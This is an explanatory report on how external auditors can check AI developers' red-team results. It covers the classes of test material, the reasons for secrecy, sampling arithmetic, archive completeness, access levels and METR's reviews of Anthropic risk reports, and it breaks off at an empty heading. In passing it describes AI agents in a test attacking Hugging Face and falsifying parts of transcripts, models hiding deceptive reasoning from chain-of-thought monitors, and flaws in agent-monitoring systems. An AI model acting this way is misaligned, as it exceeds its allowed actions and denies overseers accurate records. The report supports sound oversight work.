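# External Auditors' Access to Sensitive AI Red-Team Data

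## The test material, the parties and the reasons for secrecy

Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail, as an attacker would. Companies that build large AI models use it to find out whether a user could talk a model into giving dangerous help, such as instructions for a weapon, and they rely on the results when they tell governments and customers that a model is safe enough to release. Each exercise produces adversarial test material: prompts, attack plans, transcripts, harmful outputs, grading rules and scores. An external auditor, meaning a person or body outside the company that checks its safety claims and reports a conclusion, may need raw access to this material. Raw access means permission to read the originals rather than a summary, a score or a redacted copy, and developers have reasons to refuse it. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal,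 Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the wider dispute over auditors' access as an unresolved tug-of-war in which companies cite trade secrets and privacy.

### From one prompt to a percentage

In an invented example, a developer wants to know whether its new chatbot will help someone make a toxic chemical. It hires a chemist and gives her a written brief with the risk area, the rules of the exercise and the result that the model must never produce. Her attack plan is a role-play spread over several messages. The model refuses her first two messages. Her third wording (P) works, and the reply contains a passage of technical instructions (X). The contents of P and X do not matter to the example.

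The testing software saves a transcript, which is the full record of the attempt. It contains the two failed messages, P, X, the model version, the settings and any tools the model used. The chemist adds a category, a severity rating and a line explaining the rating. Real exercises record much the same information. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) lists what OpenAI commonly asked its testers to submit: prompt and output pairs or whole conversations, the domain of the finding, a risk level on a fixed scale, and notes on how the tester chose that level.

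To grade replies in this category, the developer has written an answer key listing the steps a working recipe would need. A reply fails the safety test if it gets enough of them right. A second AI model compares X with the key and gives it a 4 on a five-point scale, and the developer counts any score of 3 or higher as a successful attack. Of 300 attempts, 9 reach that cutoff. The attack success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts, so the developer publishes a rate of 9/300, or 3%, in its public safety report. If only 3 of the 9 scored a 5, a developer that counted only 5s would have reported 1% from the same transcripts.

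Real graders differ by more than that. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran eight automated graders over identical outputs from two small, older Meta models. On the same 520 replies from one of the models, one grader gave a success rate of 1.9% and another gave 7.7%. A human annotator (the first author, working alone) put it at 5.0%. Part of the spread was error. The highest-scoring grader counted 34 replies as successes that the human did not, and 32 of those were apparently refusals. Part of it came from the choice of cutoff, since counting only the maximum score on one grader's five-point scale lowered the rate across both models from 4.6% to 1.3%. All eight graders agreed on 928 of 1,040 replies, but the other 112 included 39 of the 48 successes that the human had found. Someone who sees only the final percentage cannot examine those 112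 replies.

### The classes of material

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes test datasets, prompts, scoring rubrics and logs of model outputs in the material a developer may need to give an auditor access to. Sorting the material into five classes helps with questions of secrecy, because material that is more dangerous to read is not always more commercially valuable.

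| Class | What it holds | Danger in the wrong hands | Commercial sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack inputs | Prompts, attack plans and staged conversations, such as P | High while the attack works | Moderate: they map the weak points of a product |
| Harmful outputs | What the model produced when an attack succeeded, such as X | From almost none (an insult) to severe (a usable laboratory protocol) | Usually low |
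| Transcripts | Inputs and outputs in order, with settings and tool use | As high as the worst passage | Often high: they can expose hidden instructions, internal tools or unreleased models |
| Grading rules and answer keys | Criteria, cutoffs and reference answers | Low for most rules; for weapons questions, an answer key can be as dangerous as X | Moderate: they take expert time to write |
| Aggregate results | Counts, success rates and general findings | Usually low | Low to moderate: a bad number helps a competitor |

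Much of this material is less sensitive than its label suggests. In the invented exercise, 291 of the 300 transcripts record failed attacks. Many attack inputs are also already public. Wan and colleagues took their 520 test requests from AdvBench, an open collection that appeared more often than any other in the 76 research papers they reviewed. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people who build or use such collections. They write prompts from scratch, adapt existing sets, or draw on recorded human conversations with models. How much protection a prompt needs depends partly on its origin. A prompt copied from a public set needs hardly any, one taken from a real user's conversation raises a privacy problem, and one that a specialist has just invented may be the most dangerous item in the archive.

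The tester's brief belongs with the attack inputs, though developers may not think of it as data. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. Some teams had published their instructions in full, some had withheld them to prevent misuse, and some mentioned red-teaming without describing the instructions. They also simulated exercises with 22,500 attacks and found that the brief's length, examples and definitions of harm all predicted the success rate. An auditor without the brief therefore lacks part of the explanation for that rate.

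Even aggregate results can be dangerous in unusual cases. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a set of guidelines from an industry body of leading AI developers, sorts information from biological safety tests into three tiers: public, shared among trusted experts, and private. The name of the tested model is normally public. The Forum would withhold it if the test found a weakness that could significantly raise the risk of biological harm, because an attacker who saw the name alongside a bad score would know which model to use.

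### Five reasons for secrecy

Developers tend to call material "sensitive" without distinguishing between at least five separate reasons for restricting it. Each reason implies a different group of people who should not see the material and a different time when the restriction can end, if ever.

The most obvious reason for secrecy is that the material could help attackers. Ahmad and colleagues warn that exposing a jailbreak (an input that gets a model to ignore its safety training) before it is widely known can speed up misuse. Once the developer has changed the model so that P no longer works, P is mostly of historical interest. Under the Forum's guidelines, knowledge of a specific vulnerability starts out private and may be shared more widely after a patch or a preset time, such as 12 months. A patch also stops the model from producing X again, but the archived copy remains just as dangerous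 because the danger lies in the chemistry. The developer may therefore be able to release part of a transcript next year, but should never release the passage containing X.

The 12 months are an illustration, not a finding, and the guidelines cover only biology. An attack that one developer has patched may still work on a rival's model, or on an older model that has been released for download and can't be recalled. So an attack should count as patched only once every model it works on has been fixed, which is harder to establish. Developers already share some of this knowledge. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, member companies signed an agreement in March 2025 to tell one another about vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks. If competitors can handle such information under an agreement, the danger to the public cannot by itself justify withholding it from every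 auditor.

A less obvious reason for secrecy is that disclosure can spoil future tests. Test questions that circulate can end up in the data on which developers train later models, by design or by accident, and a model trained on the questions will score well without being any safer. The loss can reach far beyond one exercise because developers reuse good attacks. Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI took human testers' prompts for its image generator DALL-E 3, had GPT-4 produce many similar ones, and turned the result into an automated test. Copying or publishing the questions, and above all letting them reach a training set, does the damage, so a careful auditor can read them without harming the test. The restriction can lapse when the developer retires the test.

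Trade secrets need protection from a narrower group, competitors. The companies' core concerns include leaks of intellectual property and reverse engineering, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI produced with Google's support. A transcript can contribute to both if it reveals how a safeguard works or what an unreleased model can do. A confidentiality contract and a rule against working for a rival soon afterwards address much of this risk. They would not be enough for X, where a single careless copy could do irreversible harm.

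Some test material is kept secret to protect the privacy of people who are not party to the audit. NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, gives the example of a test for discrimination in lending, which may require real applicants' personal data. Red-team transcripts can contain similar data when a model discloses someone's details or when testers start from real conversations. Redacting personal data often works well, because an auditor can usually judge whether an attack succeeded without knowing whose address the model gave away. Redaction works badly for dangerous content, because the dangerous passage is what the grader had to judge.

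Legal prohibition is the least negotiable reason for secrecy. Some test material is illegal to possess or share, and some is classified. Access to such material depends on the reader's legal standing, so a contract between a developer and an auditor cannot authorise it.

A single scale of sensitivity hides these differences. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) recommends standard corporate system access for facts about a company's structure and a clean room, with time limits and monitoring, for technical material. A clean room is a controlled workplace or computer system where people can read material but take nothing away. That is a sensible default for technical material, but for a patched attack or a retired test it would be excessive and would slow the audit for little gain in safety.

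### The parties

The developer builds the model, pays for most of the testing and holds most of the records. It often hires testing contractors, such as the chemist above. She wrote P and has read X, so the developer has already trusted at least one person outside its own staff with the worst of the material. However, she reports to the developer, whereas an external auditor's conclusion is meant for other people.

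People often confuse auditors with red-teamers, partly because the same organisation may do both jobs. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) separates three kinds of outside work. Confirmation means checking the developer's existing tests, by repeating them or by reviewing the method and reasoning. Robustness work means applying the outsider's own methods, including new attacks. Supplementation means providing the developer with expertise or extra staff, and has less to do with judging its claims. An auditor who confirms the 3% figure needs the archive: the exact prompts, the grading rule and the cutoff. The Forum concedes that such complete documentation is often hard to obtain. A red-teamer looking for new failures mainly needs a working model and could do without most of the old transcripts, though a list of known weaknesses saves effort. Brundage and colleagues use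 "audit" to mean both verifying a company's claims and evaluating its systems against relevant standards, so a full audit in their sense may require access to both the archive and a working model.

Independent evaluators include METR, which measures what models can do autonomously, Apollo Research, which looks for models that covertly pursue their own goals, and Irregular, which specialises in cybersecurity. Some work temporarily inside the developer's premises or systems as embedded assessors. Government institutes do similar testing; Hurel and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. A regulator has legal powers over the developer and may rely on an auditor's findings without reading any transcripts. The public normally gets aggregate results and has to decide whether to believe whoever vouches for them.

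An auditor may also need to keep tests secret from the developer, because a developer that knows the questions can prepare the model for them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audit criteria protected against gaming. A government institute may build tests on classified knowledge that the developer has no right to read. But a closed model normally runs on computers the developer owns or rents, so an auditor who sends it a secret question also reveals the question to the developer, unless special arrangements prevent this.

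### Encryption, keys and commitments

Encryption scrambles a file mathematically so that it looks like random data. A decryption key, in practice a long random number, reverses the process. A key of 256 binary digits has about 10^77 possible values, too many for anyone to try. A developer can therefore hand over an entire encrypted archive without revealing its contents, and only those with the key can read it. A key holder is a party that can decrypt the material, alone or together with others. Encryption no longer protects a transcript once someone has opened it, because that person can remember it, photograph it or pass it on.

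A commitment lets a developer prove later that nobody has altered a file. The developer runs the archive through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint of fixed length. Changing one comma in one transcript produces a completely different fingerprint, and with a sound hash function, nobody knows a practical way to construct a second archive with the same fingerprint. If the developer publishes the fingerprint in March, an auditor who receives the archive in June can compute it again and check that the two match. If the contents are short or easy to guess, the developer mixes in a secret random number before hashing, since otherwise an outsider could hash likely contents until one matched the published fingerprint.

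A match shows that the archive is the one from March, but not that it was complete then, so a developer that had already deleted the transcript containing P and X would pass the check. Auditors can use the same device by publishing a commitment to their secret questions before testing starts and revealing the questions afterwards. The developer can then confirm that nobody changed the test after seeing the model's answers.

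## How much raw material an audit conclusion requires

An auditor can check some safety claims without reading any transcripts but must read thousands to check others, so it is hard to settle in general how much raw access auditors should have. It becomes easier once the developer and the auditor agree on the exact statement the auditor will sign, because they can then work out the least evidence that would support it. The auditor should not sign without that evidence, and the developer has no reason to share anything beyond it.

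The published debate began with access to the model rather than to the archive of tests. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) made the original case against black-box audits, in which the auditor can only send inputs to a model and see its outputs. As far as the public knew, most outside audits of leading companies' models were black-box at the time. Casper and colleagues objected that an auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so the result depends on which ones the auditor thinks of.

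"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" calls for auditors to have white-box access, which means they can see all of a model's internal workings and retrain it. It also calls for "outside-the-box" access to code, documentation, data and the findings of the developer's own evaluations, which include red-team records. White-box access can't replace outside-the-box access, because an auditor could have a complete copy of a model and still not know how the developer had tested it.

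### Five claims and the least evidence for each

Suppose a developer reports that 1% of attacks on its chatbot succeeded, that it has since fixed the failures, and that it considers the overall risk low. An auditor who endorses that statement endorses five claims: the totals are right, the grading is right, the tests covered the threat, the developer fixed the failures, and the overall risk is low.

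To check the totals, the auditor needs a list of every attempt, with a serial number, a date, the model version and the grade, plus the rule for what counts as one attempt. That rule can change the success rate. The chemist in the invented example sent three messages in the attempt that worked. If all 300 attempts took three messages and the developer counted each message as an attack, 9 successes in 300 would become 9 in 900, and the rate would fall from 3% to 1%. This check needs no raw access because the list contains no prompts or outputs, but it is hard to know whether the list is complete.

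To check grading, an auditor has to see what the grader saw. At minimum, this means the grading rules, the cutoff, and a random sample of transcripts from both sides of the cutoff, with the harmful passages left in. A sample containing only transcripts graded as successes could reveal overcounting but not undercounting. Whoever reads the transcripts also needs expertise in the subject, since only someone who knows chemistry can tell whether a chemical recipe would work.

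Whether the tests covered the threat depends on what the testers tried, how skilled they were, how long they had, and whether the model's safeguards were on. The auditor can learn most of this from the testers' brief and a breakdown of the attacks by type. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose that developers disclose the sample size and the percentage of the relevant range of cases that the tests covered. That percentage is only as reliable as the list of cases used to calculate it, and nobody has a list of all possible attacks. A few complete transcripts also help. Charnock and colleagues point out that transcripts can show whether a model did badly at a dangerous task because it lacked the ability or because the testers made a poor attempt. But an auditor who is to vouch for coverage should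 also add some attacks of its own, because the records include only attacks the testers thought of.

To confirm that the developer fixed the failures, the auditor needs the exact attacks that succeeded and a way to run them on the current model. One refusal proves little, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If an attack still works on one try in ten, the auditor has to run it 29 times for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. The auditor also needs to test close variants, since a developer can block one wording and leave the model vulnerable to another. Auditors do not always complete these checks. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system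 in pilot review*, OpenAI told them that it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but they said that they had not verified the fixes.

Red-team transcripts alone cannot establish that the overall risk is low, however many there are. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an audit draws the wrong conclusion about a company from accurate findings about what it examined. A flagship chatbot may pass every test while staff use an internal model with fewer safeguards, or the developer may connect the chatbot to a new tool a week after the audit. Evidence about overall risk must also include how the company uses and monitors its models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models,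 along with non-public information about the models' capabilities, how it used and monitored AI internally, and the pace of progress.

A reviewer with access to confidential material may still be unable to endorse a broad claim about risk. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR examined Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. Anthropic had shared non-public documents for the review, but METR still did not think the company's report adequately supported its conclusion.

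### A sample of 300

The grading claim creates the most direct conflict between an auditor's need for transcripts and a developer's wish to withhold them. Simple arithmetic gives the number of transcripts the auditor has to read.

A developer reports 10,000 attacks, of which it graded 100 as successes and 9,900 as failures. The auditor reads all 100 successes and agrees with every grade, which rules out overcounting. Undercounting is the bigger worry, because each missed success makes the model look safer than it is. So the auditor also reads a random sample of 300 failures and finds no grading errors.

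Some errors may remain among the 9,600 unread failures. Let p be the share of the 9,900 that were really successes. The chance that one randomly drawn transcript has the right grade is 1 − p, and the chance that all 300 do is roughly (1 − p)^300. If p were 1%, that would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. So if the error rate were 1% or higher, a sample of this size would include at least one error about 95% of the time or more. Statisticians therefore call 1% the 95% upper bound on the error rate. The rule of three, a shortcut for samples with no errors, gives nearly the same bound of about 3/n for a sample of n items, here 3/300.

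One percent of 9,900 is 99, so up to about 99 successes may be hidden among the "failures". That would bring the total to 199 and the true success rate to almost 2%, twice the published figure. (The formula assumes an infinite archive. Allowing for the archive's actual size lowers the limit from 99 to 96.) The sample doesn't suggest that the rate actually is 2%, only that it is unlikely to be higher. If the decision to release the model would be the same at 1% and at 2%, 300 transcripts are enough.

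A random sample of 300 transcripts is far too small if the danger lies in a handful of cases. Suppose five of the 9,900 transcripts contain a usable weapons protocol that the grader missed. The chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − (1 − 300/9,900)^5, or about 14%. To have a 90% chance of catching one, the auditor would need to read about 3,650 transcripts.

| Failures read, with no error found | Share of the 9,900 | Hidden successes that the auditor cannot rule out (95% confidence) | Chance of catching at least one of five catastrophic cases |
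|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 290 | 5% |
| 300 | 3% | 96 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 28 | 41% |
| 3,650 | 37% | 6 | 90% |

At 15 minutes each, 3,650 transcripts would take one reader about 23 working weeks. An auditor can usually find rare disasters with less reading by choosing transcripts deliberately instead of at random. If a weapons protocol could appear only in the 600 attempts on chemical and biological topics, reading those 600 would turn up all five, provided the developer had labelled the topics correctly. The auditor can also run a second automated grader over all 9,900 transcripts and read the ones on which the two graders disagree. The comparison by Wan and colleagues gives some reason to expect this to work, since most of the successes their human annotator found were among the few replies on which the graders disagreed. Only the second grader, and not the auditor's staff, would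 need the full text of every transcript, and the staff might run the grader in a secure enclave, a hardware-isolated part of a processor whose contents the machine's operator cannot read.

These figures hold only if the auditor notices every error in the transcripts. An auditor who notices only 80% of the errors has in effect read 240 transcripts, which raises the upper bound to 1.25%, or about 124 hidden successes.

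The arithmetic also requires every transcript to have the same chance of selection. If the developer picks 300 that it considers typical, a clean result is compatible with any error rate, even if the developer is honest, since people tend to pick tidy examples. The developer should also fix a numbered list of transcripts and publish a commitment to each one before the auditor draws the numbers. Otherwise, the developer could quietly regrade or edit the 300 selected files before delivering them.

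A developer may still refuse to show some of the chosen transcripts. Under a rule that Brundage and colleagues borrow from financial auditing, the auditor should draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification. In the example, ten unexplained refusals out of 300 would count as ten errors. Across 9,900 transcripts, that is about 330 hidden successes, which gives a developer with nothing to hide a reason to supply the files or justify withholding them.

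### Transcripts missing from the archive

Sampling cannot show that the archive is complete. Suppose the testers made 10,400 attempts, but 400 transcripts disappeared before anyone compiled the list. The auditor could sample only from the remaining 10,000 and would get the same clean result no matter how damning the missing 400 were. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem and regard it as a core difficulty at high levels of assurance.

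The problem came up in the investigation of a serious incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents meant to be isolated during a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, the AI model-sharing platform. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that OpenAI set the dates in scope and supplied the data. The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, had planned a single two-day visit. They made a second visit partly because their first report had raised questions about how OpenAI had constructed the datasets, and a third because they had noted in their second report that the data were incomplete. OpenAI then gave them a more comprehensive set of transcripts, which still lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity. The investigators say OpenAI cooperated throughout, so a record can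 have large gaps even when no one means to hide anything.

An auditor can detect missing transcripts more easily if the developer commits to each one while the tests are running. The testing software gives each attempt a serial number when it starts and sends a fingerprint of the finished transcript to an outside party within minutes. If the developer later drops an embarrassing transcript, the outside party will have a fingerprint that matches no file. The method cannot detect attacks run outside the logging system or show that the log was accurate when the software recorded it. In the Hugging Face case, Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that they evaluated, though only on a small scale. In an October 2026 post listed in its *Updates*, METR argued that developers should protect their tools for observing AI systems as security-critical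 infrastructure, because the systems have started to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

Independent counts take less work and reveal almost nothing secret. Billing records for the model, server logs and contractors' invoices give some idea of how many attacks took place, and the red team does not normally control them. If the servers handled 10,400 test conversations and the archive holds 10,000, the auditor can ask about the other 400, and the developer has to explain them, even if the cause is innocent, such as crashed runs. Brundage and colleagues propose a larger version of this check, in which auditors would account for a company's computing power to find out whether it has built or run important systems they have not seen. They concede that this is technically hard, and that at lower levels of assurance auditors will probably have to take claims about computing on trust.

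The auditor can also plant known attacks by having a tester run, say, 30 of them during the exercise without telling the developer which ones they are. The auditor later looks for them in the archive. If the archive had lost a random 10% of its transcripts, the chance that all 30 survived would be about 4%. That figure assumes random deletion, but a developer that wanted to hide something would delete successful attacks. Some of the planted attacks therefore have to succeed, and the developer's staff must be unable to recognise them. Planted attacks also test the grading, since the auditor already knows what grade each should have received.

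None of these methods would reliably uncover tests that the developer had run on separate machines and kept secret. Brundage and colleagues suggest relying on employees to report such tests, with protected channels and even bounties for whistleblowers.

### Where the published access levels put red-team data

Two proposals from January 2026 sort auditors' access into levels, but they use similar abbreviations for different things. Charnock and colleagues define three Access Levels (AL1 to AL3), which describe what an evaluator receives. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4), which describe how much confidence a reader can place in the auditor's conclusion, and they specify the access each level typically requires.

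| Level | Red-team data that the auditor gets | What the auditor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Assertions about the developer's internal tests | Nearly everything about those tests |
| AL2 | A detailed description of the methods behind the reported results | That the developer followed the methods and graded correctly |
| AL3 | Full internal reports, transcripts and sets of adversarial prompts | That the archive is complete |
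| AAL-1 | A limited amount of non-public information, with written statements from the company | Most of what the company says |
| AAL-2 | Samples of testing logs; the auditor also repeats some of the internal tests | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3 | Detailed logs, with authority to examine any system, process or decision | That the monitoring works as intended |
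| AAL-4 | Tamper-evident logs across the company's infrastructure | Very little, apart from evasion techniques that nobody has yet thought of |

In the example of the 10,000 attacks, an auditor at AL2 would get a good account of how the developer graded its transcripts but could not check whether the grades were right. That check becomes possible only at AL3. On Brundage and colleagues' scale, it becomes possible at AAL-2, where the auditor first sees samples of testing logs. They say an auditor at that level can detect cherry-picked results but not a long-running effort at concealment.

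This difference matters in practice because both groups recommend the second level of their own scale for the near future. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly within reach of the leading companies and AL3 beyond the current state of the art. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. A company could therefore meet AL2 without showing anyone a transcript, but not AAL-2.

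The access levels that Charnock and colleagues propose also bundle transcripts with things that an auditor of the 1% figure does not need. AL3 includes full access to the model's internals, which are commercially far more sensitive than most failed attacks and would not help anyone check a grade. But Charnock and colleagues say that companies need not grant the same level in every respect, so an auditor who starts from the claim would ask for AL3 information with little or no access to the model.

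The January paper's classification of advanced practice has also dated quickly, at least for incident investigations. In August 2026, OpenAI gave the Hugging Face investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts from an internal evaluation, the kind of material the paper reserved for its highest level.

Time can limit an audit as much as secrecy does. Charnock and colleagues put AL1 and AL2 at 20 business days or more, following the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but note that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. They also observe that extra information is much less useful to an evaluator who has no time to use it. Reading the 100 successes and 300 failures in the example would take one person two and a half weeks at 15 minutes each. Cost can also limit an audit. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very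 loosely, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. They did not consider AAL-3 or AAL-4 feasible yet.

### Incidents and alignment

When testers attack a chatbot to see whether it will give dangerous help, the harmful output is usually the finding. When an AI agent misbehaves, an investigator has to work out what the agent was trying to do, and its final output is poor evidence of that. In a June progress report, METR (2026) charted incidents by how far the agent had knowingly gone beyond the user's intended limits and by what it had done to avoid detection. To judge whether an agent acted knowingly, an investigator needs the whole sequence of actions and, where it exists, the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out as it works toward an answer.

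METR set out what a root-cause investigation requires in a proposal of July 28, 2026. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to establish how far the misbehaviour went and whether the agent would have gone further in other circumstances, then look for the cause in the model's training. Investigators would need to run all the models involved and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. To reconstruct what happened, they would need complete transcripts or the test environments themselves, as well as interviews with staff. They would also need to run automated classifiers over the training data, for example to count how often similar incidents had occurred during training. For a deeper investigation, METR suggests ablation tests, in which the developer removes part of the training data to see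 how the model's behaviour changes.

METR is asking for far more than an auditor needs to check a success rate, and it accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. It suggests narrower early investigations to give the public the basic facts sooner. For the training data, however, METR asks only to run searches, as the data is too large to read anyway. The developer could in principle permit these searches without letting any of the data leave its systems.

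Volume is a problem even with transcripts. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, and used roughly $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. An auditor with this kind of raw access has to rely on software for most of the reading. Because the software may misread transcripts, the auditor ought to check a random sample of its readings by hand, just as it would check the developer's.

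Access has moved some way towards what METR asked for. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that by October 2026 Anthropic had given six METR employees access to internal tools and systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Such arrangements are voluntary, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders can see and which risks they investigate.

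### The case for fewer readers

Security engineers follow a principle called least privilege, under which each person gets access only to what the job requires. This principle supports a serious objection to sharing transcripts with auditors at all, because each additional reader could leak them through a laptop, a mailbox or memory. If each reader had an independent 1% chance per year of causing a leak (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 10% with ten readers and about 39% with fifty.

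Auditors are also targets. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents from that year in which outsiders tried to get into its systems. In March, attackers stole a key for using public AI models, and later someone systematically probed its internet-facing infrastructure. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information either time, so the incidents are not evidence that auditors leak data. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator who works for several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

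One response is to restrict who can read the data. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries, such as aviation and nuclear security. They found that public bodies tended to be more involved where the information was sensitive, the harm to outsiders potentially large and the checking expensive. They recommended that public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests of AI models, especially those that require access to a model's internals. They described who audits each industry but did not measure whether government auditors keep secrets better than private ones.

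A second argument for least privilege is that old logs may not be worth the risk. They record attacks that the developer already knows about, often on a version of the model that it has since changed, and an auditor with three weeks might learn more by attacking the current system. Two 2026 exercises on METR's list of updates, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, support this. In each, one or two outside researchers spent three weeks attacking the company's system for monitoring its own AI agents, and they found vulnerabilities that METR describes as novel. But neither exercise was done with little access. In the OpenAI exercise, the researchers could consult internal code, documentation and some of the technical staff.

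However, an auditor cannot verify the developer's own record by running new attacks. Suppose the auditor runs 500 attacks and 15 succeed, a rate of 3%, where the developer had reported 1%. The auditor may be better at attacking, the developer may have misgraded its transcripts, or the model may have changed since, and the auditor cannot tell which from the success rates alone. Repeating the developer's own attacks would come closer to verifying the record, but the auditor would need the prompts and the old version of the model. Because replies vary from run to run, it still would not learn how the developer had graded any particular transcript.

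Auditors need the developer's red-team record even when they measure the risk directly, though a defender of least privilege could argue that direct measurement makes the record largely unnecessary. A small team with a few weeks cannot test as much as the developer does, and for most of the year governments and customers have only the developer's figures. Without access to the record, an auditor has to treat the results of all 10,000 of the developer's attacks as unverified. If it checks 400 of the transcripts and finds them in order, it has grounds for relying on the other 9,600 and can use its own attacks to test threats that the developer neglected.

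Taken literally, least privilege limits people to what their job requires, so auditors who must confirm the grading can have access to transcripts. But the principle does rule out giving the whole archive to the whole team. A statistician can check the totals from the list of attempts and draw the sample without reading a prompt. A chemist can judge the dozen transcripts that depend on chemistry without seeing the rest. Brundage and colleagues mention this kind of compartmentalisation as an established way of protecting confidential material. It reduces what any one person could leak, though someone still has to combine the findings and sign the conclusion.

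If a developer is unwilling to show even 300 transcripts, the auditor can still sign a narrower statement, for example that the totals match the server logs and that the auditor did not examine the grading. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors should always disclose their access and methods, because nobody can interpret an audit's result without knowing both.

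## What outside reviewers saw in recent audits, and what it changed

METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, or chapters of them, five times between October 2025 and November 2026. In these reports, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe. METR usually got a confidential version of the report and some of the evidence behind it, but not the complete test transcripts. The reviews are therefore better evidence on whether confidential material can change a reviewer's mind than on how much full transcripts help an auditor.

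### A corrected answer in the 2025 pilot

The first review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), dealt with the risk that a model would act on its own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. It gave METR the unredacted report, a draft critique by its own stress-testing team, sample data from its tests for misaligned behaviour, and the evidence it had used to rule that Opus 4 was below its threshold for dangerous autonomy. METR could also ask Apollo Research what it had seen when testing an early version of Opus 4. METR does not describe the sample data as randomly drawn, so the data could show what the tests were like but could not be used to estimate an error rate.

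Anthropic cut fairly little from the public version, mainly technical details of how it trains its models and how one generation differs from the next. METR thought the cuts were reasonable. It saw more than the public did but could not verify some of the information, including Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had effectively gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

The review took just under ten weeks, and both documents changed during that time. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant. METR agreed that the risk was low. It relied on redacted information to agree that the conclusion also covered Opus 4.1, so outsiders cannot verify that part.

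The most instructive correction came after METR sent Anthropic a questionnaire asking it to confirm a list of assumptions. One was that training had not penalised the model for writing out reasoning about deception or other misbehaviour. Such penalties can teach a model to leave this reasoning out of its chain of thought but still act on it, so anyone monitoring the chain of thought would miss the problem. Anthropic first answered that the amount of such penalisation had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

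METR's main remaining disagreement was about the same weakness. It thought Opus 4 could in theory be doing misaligned reasoning "instinctually", without writing it down. This made METR slightly less confident in the conclusion, but METR still accepted it, partly because Opus 4's abilities were so limited.

Reading more test transcripts might not have exposed the error, because a transcript records what the model wrote during a test but not what training had rewarded or punished months earlier. METR got the correction by asking a precise question and following up.

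The reliability of written answers depends on the honesty and care of the people who give them, so METR got permission to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. It completed only one interview before publication. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one employee's account is weak reassurance. METR acknowledged at the time that its methods would not have withstood a developer trying to game the review.

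### Two reviews in the spring of 2026

In March, METR (2026) published two reviews of Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. One covered the February 11 version and the other a revised version that METR received on March 3. METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public text, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. The process took about a month.

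In its May review, METR found the argument of the February 2026 chapter on automated research inadequate. METR had new confidential documents for the review, as well as some it had kept from an earlier one. Anthropic's case relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. Anthropic planned changes to the chapter, and METR wrote an updated review that took them into account.

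### October 2026: monitoring weaker than it looked

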